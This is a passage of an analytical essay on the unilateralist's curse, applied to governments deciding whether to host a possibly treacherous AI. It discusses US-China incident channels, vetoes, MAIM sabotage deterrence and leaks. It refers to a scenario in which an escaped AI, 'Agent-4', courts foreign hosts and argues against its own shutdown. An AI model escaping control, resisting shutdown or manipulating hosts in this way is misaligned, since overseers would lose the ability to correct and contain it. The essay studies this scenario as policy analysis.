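The two most powerful factions, the United States and China, have an agreement. On September 25 and 26, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits." The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence," Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text calls it AI. Neither quoted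 passage commits either government to share test results, hold a vote or refuse anything.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help a government with poor tests, but the two countries could share methods without sharing findings. Bessent also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

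The incident channel could be more useful against the curse than the talks. If an AI escaped from an American company and began making offers to foreign governments, Beijing would learn from a prompt warning where its offer came from. Governments that reported such offers to each other would also learn how many factions the AI had approached, which each needs to know to correct its own estimate of the AI's trustworthiness.

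Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

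A warning from a rival would also be hard to believe. Beijing might suspect that Washington wanted to deny it a useful AI, and Agent-4 tells its hosts something similar about its own shutdown. The channel would be more credible if each side sent evidence that the other could check, or if past warnings had turned out to be true and the sender had lost something by sending them.

Even a perfect partnership between the two would leave most of the curse in place if other factions could host the AI. If two of the eleven factions pooled their estimates and acted as one, the chance that at least one faction lets in the dangerous AI would fall from 65% to 59%. If those two were the only possible hosts, the same partnership would lower the chance from 17% to 3%. The value of the dialogue therefore depends on how many other governments, companies and armed groups could run a powerful AI, which in turn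 depends on who controls the chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and went a little further. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. This rule limits what a host may let an AI do, and it applies directly to the hosts in Veld's scenario who hand their targeting to Agent-4. But a person who approves targets chosen by the AI still depends on the AI's honesty. By November 28, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's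 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

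## When one faction can block, and the case for acting alone

Requiring every faction's consent to admit an AI stops the most trusting faction from admitting it alone, but lets the most suspicious one block it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this reverses the curse. When any member of a group can spoil an initiative, the member with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it goes ahead, so good initiatives fail too often even if nobody is biased. Their oldest example is a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and everything does except one giantess.

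### The most suspicious member decides

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto any non-procedural resolution. Suppose all five judged resolutions honestly, with the same random errors as the agents in the original model. At least one would veto a resolution worth +1 about 58% of the time, while a resolution worth −1 would pass about once in 10,000 times. These are the earlier figures for five agents, with good and bad swapped.

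Real vetoes are harder to interpret. The Soviet Union often blocked new members in the Council's early years. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticizing Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes reflect national interests but think others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. They cite the American veto in 2011 of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, which Washington said would impede peace talks. That defense is weak evidence of honest disagreement, because a government protecting an ally would say the same.

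A member with a veto can correct for the curse much as a lone acceptor can. Its veto changes the outcome only if everyone else approves, so it should judge the initiative as if everyone else had approved. Suppose eleven factions are considering an AI to run a shared missile-warning system. The AI's true risk is 10%, and each faction vetoes it if its raw estimate is above 20%. At least one faction then vetoes it 96% of the time. On the assumptions behind the earlier payoff table, each faction should veto only if its raw estimate is above about 43%. The AI is then approved 87% of the time. An AI with a 40% risk is still approved only about 0.3% of the time, because all eleven estimates would have to fall below the threshold. The rule fails if factions approve without assessing the AI because they expect another faction to veto.

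A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it gives each of them a veto too. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on binding agreements, adds that a single party can usually withdraw later, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A treaty to refuse suspect AIs would therefore face spoilers before and after it took effect, and the likeliest spoiler would be the faction that trusted the AI most. A faction that hosts the AI alone can be described as either acting or spoiling, but the direction of the curse depends on which outcome one faction can bring about by itself.

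### Attacking a project that one rival fears

A faction can also block an AI by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by missile. They hoped to turn these threats into a stable deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that under MAIM, sabotage of AI projects comes "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats." The rival most alarmed by a project therefore decides whether it is sabotaged.

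Suppose an attack is worthwhile only if a project has more than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. The true chance is 20%, and rivals' estimates have the usual standard deviation of 15 points. One rival would attack by mistake 2% of the time, but with ten rivals, at least one would do so 21% of the time. If the true chance were 70%, two rivals would both fail to attack less than 1% of the time. Extra rivals therefore add many false alarms and hardly any protection, unless they all tend to miss the same thing.

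Jason Ross Arnold worries about both kinds of error in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was close to superintelligence, or it might miss a new design that needed few chips. Because a late response could be fatal, each side has a reason to strike before it is sure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which one power hides its work and another fires missiles at a data center it wrongly believes is training the most advanced AI. Secrecy makes estimates noisier. If their standard deviation were 25 points, at least one of ten rivals would attack the harmless project 71% of the time.

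Nuclear deterrence has less trouble with this because everyone can see a nuclear strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, names that clear red line as one reason nuclear deterrence works. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of deterrence and finds that MAIM in its current form falls short. The danger of an AI project is an estimate, so governments can disagree about whether the project has crossed the line.

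Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals reduce the danger. They want rivals to discuss red lines, verify one another's projects and start with mild sabotage. The case for verification is strong. If it cut the standard deviation of rivals' estimates to 10 points, the chance that at least one of ten would mistakenly attack would fall from 21% to about 1%. But governments would be tempted to use mild sabotage at a lower level of fear. If rivals launched cyberattacks whenever their estimate exceeded 30%, at least one of ten would attack the harmless project 95% of the time. Starting with mild sabotage is an improvement only if small attacks don't lead to large ones.

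MAIM also conflicts with the effort to keep a suspect AI away from willing hosts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a regime of threatened sabotage requires projects to be secure enough to keep their AI from non-state groups but exposed enough for other countries to watch and sabotage. An opening that lets a foreign government see inside a project might also let the AI's weights leak, and every copy abroad creates another possible host.

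In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. His calculation includes one attacker, China, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete. Russia might then attack out of desperation rather than because of a mistaken estimate.

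A government that thinks it should attack can ask why no other rival has. If the others have equally good spies and little to lose by attacking, their restraint suggests that the government has overrated the danger. Their restraint is much weaker evidence about the project if they are holding back because they fear retaliation.

### Final acceptance and temporary refusal

In the basic model the two curses are equally strong, but a faction that wrongly refuses an AI can usually accept it next year, whereas a faction that wrongly accepts one may never get the chance to expel it.

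Suppose that waiting a year costs a faction a fraction *d* of the gain from a trustworthy AI, and that there is a probability *c* that another year of tests would expose a treacherous one. Accepting now is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*, as before. Waiting, and accepting if nothing turns up, is worth

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

Waiting is better when *p* × *c* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *d* × *B*. At the acceptance threshold, *p* × *L* equals (1 − *p*) × *B*, so a faction at that threshold should wait if *c* is greater than *d*. If a year's delay forfeits a tenth of the gain, a test is worth the delay for that faction when its chance of exposing treachery is better than one in ten. For a faction that puts the risk at 10%, with a loss four times the gain, that chance must exceed 22.5%.

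This makes mistaken acceptance the more serious error when tests have some power. If the AI always behaves well under examination, *c* is close to zero and the faction can rely only on its prior.

A reversible veto can still do great damage if a group keeps using it. In the missile-warning example, eleven factions that each veto any AI whose risk they estimate at above 20% would approve the 10%-risk AI only about once in 25 reviews, even if they made new, independent errors in every review.

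Some refusals are also irreversible. A faction that is losing a war may not survive to reconsider, and people who would have received a new medicine this year may be dead by next year. A preventive strike is at least as irreversible as an acceptance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND report, instead recommends that the United States become more resilient to whatever advanced AI brings and keep its long-term options open. A faction that can survive a rival's success has less need to accept a suspect AI or to bomb another faction's.

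### Have mavericks done more good than harm?

The best-known objection to the principle of conformity is that history seems to favor people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents, whom most of their contemporaries opposed, often started what people now regard as progress. In their 2013 working paper, they called it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, centers its case on this concession and adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman.

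Most of these four cases do not test the principle. Tubman led people out of slavery and Schindler protected Jews from the Nazis, but their opponents disagreed with their aims, not just their means. Semmelweis urged doctors to disinfect their hands, which any hospital could have stopped doing if the results were bad. Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a 1983 warning of American missiles as a false alarm, was a lone blocker, and the retaliation he may have prevented would have been irreversible.

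Harmful mavericks are also easier to forget. Armstrong mentions leaded gasoline, which its designer introduced in the 1920s, when governments could not catch the danger. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that lone actors' successes may have been rarer than their failures but more spectacular.

The model predicts that mavericks will have a good record. In the payoff table, five agents who each act on their own estimates gain 0.211 on average, which is much better than never acting, but they would gain 0.332 with the right threshold. So even if unilateral action has been good on balance, somewhat less of it might have been better.

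Bostrom and colleagues also allow that past successes may have been luck, since an irrationally confident gambler can still win. One might object that such luck would not last for centuries, but they answer that the many gambles of scientists and inventors may amount to one large bet on the benefits of science, which happened to succeed. This is possible, but one could use the same reply to defend almost any principle that history seemed to contradict.

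The objection applies poorly to an AI that may be untrustworthy. Armstrong notes that a market society gains from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because it keeps the few successes. That works when each failure does limited harm. One success in a hundred would not make up for a failure that ended human control of the future, and people looking back will never find such a failure in their own past. A commenter under the forum post argued that unilateralism is good "until it suddenly isn't," and another replied that every age could say so. But the case for caution requires only that the particular action be hard to reverse, whether or not this age is special.

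### Adding caution to caution

People already have many reasons to go along with others. The forum post lists the pressure to agree shown in Solomon Asch's experiments, loyalty to friends, and punishments ranging from lawsuits to execution. Its author regards the principle of conformity as one more thing that slows progress.

Correcting for the curse can hurt agents who are already cautious enough. Suppose five agents in the payoff table are so afraid of blame that they act only on estimates above 1.13, which is the best threshold. Their payoff is 0.332. If they learn about the curse and raise their threshold by another 1.13, it falls to 0.215, barely more than the 0.211 that agents with no caution get. Bostrom and colleagues accept the point and compare the result to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They think the principle matters more in modern science than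 in Galileo's day because science now rewards originality.

A faction facing a suspect AI may already be too cautious, which could cancel the curse. Experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that fear of blame seldom cancels it except in small groups. Fear of offending an ally might do more, as it does for the countries that side with Washington in Veld's scenario. But an isolated regime feels little of that pressure, and it is also among the most likely to accept.

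The post also argues that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harm. Most governments may understand that a hostile AI would be dangerous, but they can still misjudge whether this AI is hostile, and those errors cause the curse.

### Coordination among the powerful

Bostrom and colleagues' working paper also raises the worry that teaching powerful groups to act together makes them more powerful. For example, if mafia bosses formed a cartel that any of them could destroy by leaving, deferring to one another would make the cartel last longer and leave everyone else worse off.

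The factions able to host a strong AI are already powerful, because they have the chips. If they agreed to refuse AIs they called suspect, they could apply the label to any system that threatened their lead. Weaker countries would have good reason to ask who had tested the AI and whether they could see the results.

If the AI is truly suspect, though, outsiders also benefit from the refusal, because a betrayal would harm them too. They have more to fear from an agreement to accept the AI. If three governments hosted a dangerous AI after a careful vote, they would have followed a procedure that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but the rest of the world would have had no say. The power objection is therefore strongest against joint hosting.

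### Ellsberg and the choice of voters

Daniel Ellsberg had clearance to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and he leaked it to the press. Most others with clearance presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Many people think that would have been the wrong result.

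Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote could include more people. The American public and opponents of the war abroad might well have favored publication. One reason to distrust the narrower vote, given by a commenter under the forum post, is that many of those with clearance had taken part in what the papers exposed. They could as easily have stayed silent to protect themselves as because they thought publication was wrong.

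The reply is reasonable, but it lets a lone actor choose a group that agrees with him. In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments were thought to know. Its staff believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite, and they accepted that publication might help other countries build the weapon. They could have claimed the public was on their side. A stricter test is to count everyone a mistake would harm, including people who would never have heard of the decision.

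By that test, an engineer who leaks evidence that an AI has deceived its developers has a good claim to Ellsberg's defense. The leak gives other factions information they can check for themselves and makes their estimates less noisy. Leaking the AI's weights is quite different, because it exposes everyone to the danger before anyone has had a chance to judge it. The same is true of a faction that hosts the AI in secret. Widening the vote to the billions of people who would bear the risk makes that faction's case harder to defend, since it must then count on their approval.

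### A lone faction with better evidence

The hardest objection concerns a faction that disagrees with the rest because it knows more. Suppose its tests of the AI have a standard deviation of 5 points, while its ten rivals' tests have one of 15 points. Everyone starts from a prior of 20% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the faction's result is 13%. Because its tests are precise, shrinking the result toward the prior raises it only to 13.7%, and accepting looks worth about 0.32*B*.

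Now the faction supposes that all ten rivals have tested the AI independently and refused it because their results were above 20%. Its estimate rises to about 24%, and accepting would lose 0.18*B* on average. Tests three times as precise can outweigh at most five such refusals.

The answer changes if the rivals have all relied on the same report. Ten refusals then count as one, the estimate is about 15%, and accepting is worth 0.24*B*. A commenter under the forum post gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so that anyone counting opinions would mistake the guru's view for a broad consensus. If the faction could show that the report was a forgery, the refusals would provide no evidence and the estimate would return to 13.7%.

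A well-informed minority can be right to go against everybody else, but it needs to know why the others disagree and to be right about the quality of its own evidence. Several of the eleven factions may believe that their own tests are the best. If the minority's tests are no better than its rivals', its estimate after ten independent refusals should be 37%.

Even the faction with the 15% estimate should probably not accept at once. It can show its evidence to its rivals and let them repeat the tests. If the delay loses a tenth of the gain, waiting is worthwhile as long as the rivals' scrutiny has more than a 14% chance of exposing a treacherous AI. The same commenter advised factions to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The faction's evidence is useful to the others only if the faction has formed its own opinion, and it can share that opinion without hosting the AI. If the evidence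 is too sensitive to share, a third party that both sides trusted might check it.

A well-informed pessimist is in a better position. Suppose the faction with the precise tests estimates a 27% chance that the AI is treacherous, its ten rivals have all approved the AI, and it holds a veto. The rivals' independent approvals lower its estimate to about 16%, so if its decision were final, it should let the AI in. But if it can block the AI for a year, losing a tenth of the gain, while the others examine its evidence, the block is worthwhile if they have better than a 13% chance of exposing a treacherous AI. This supports vetoes that lapse unless the holder produces evidence. The argument doesn't extend to a missile strike, which would do far more harm than a year's delay and could start a war.
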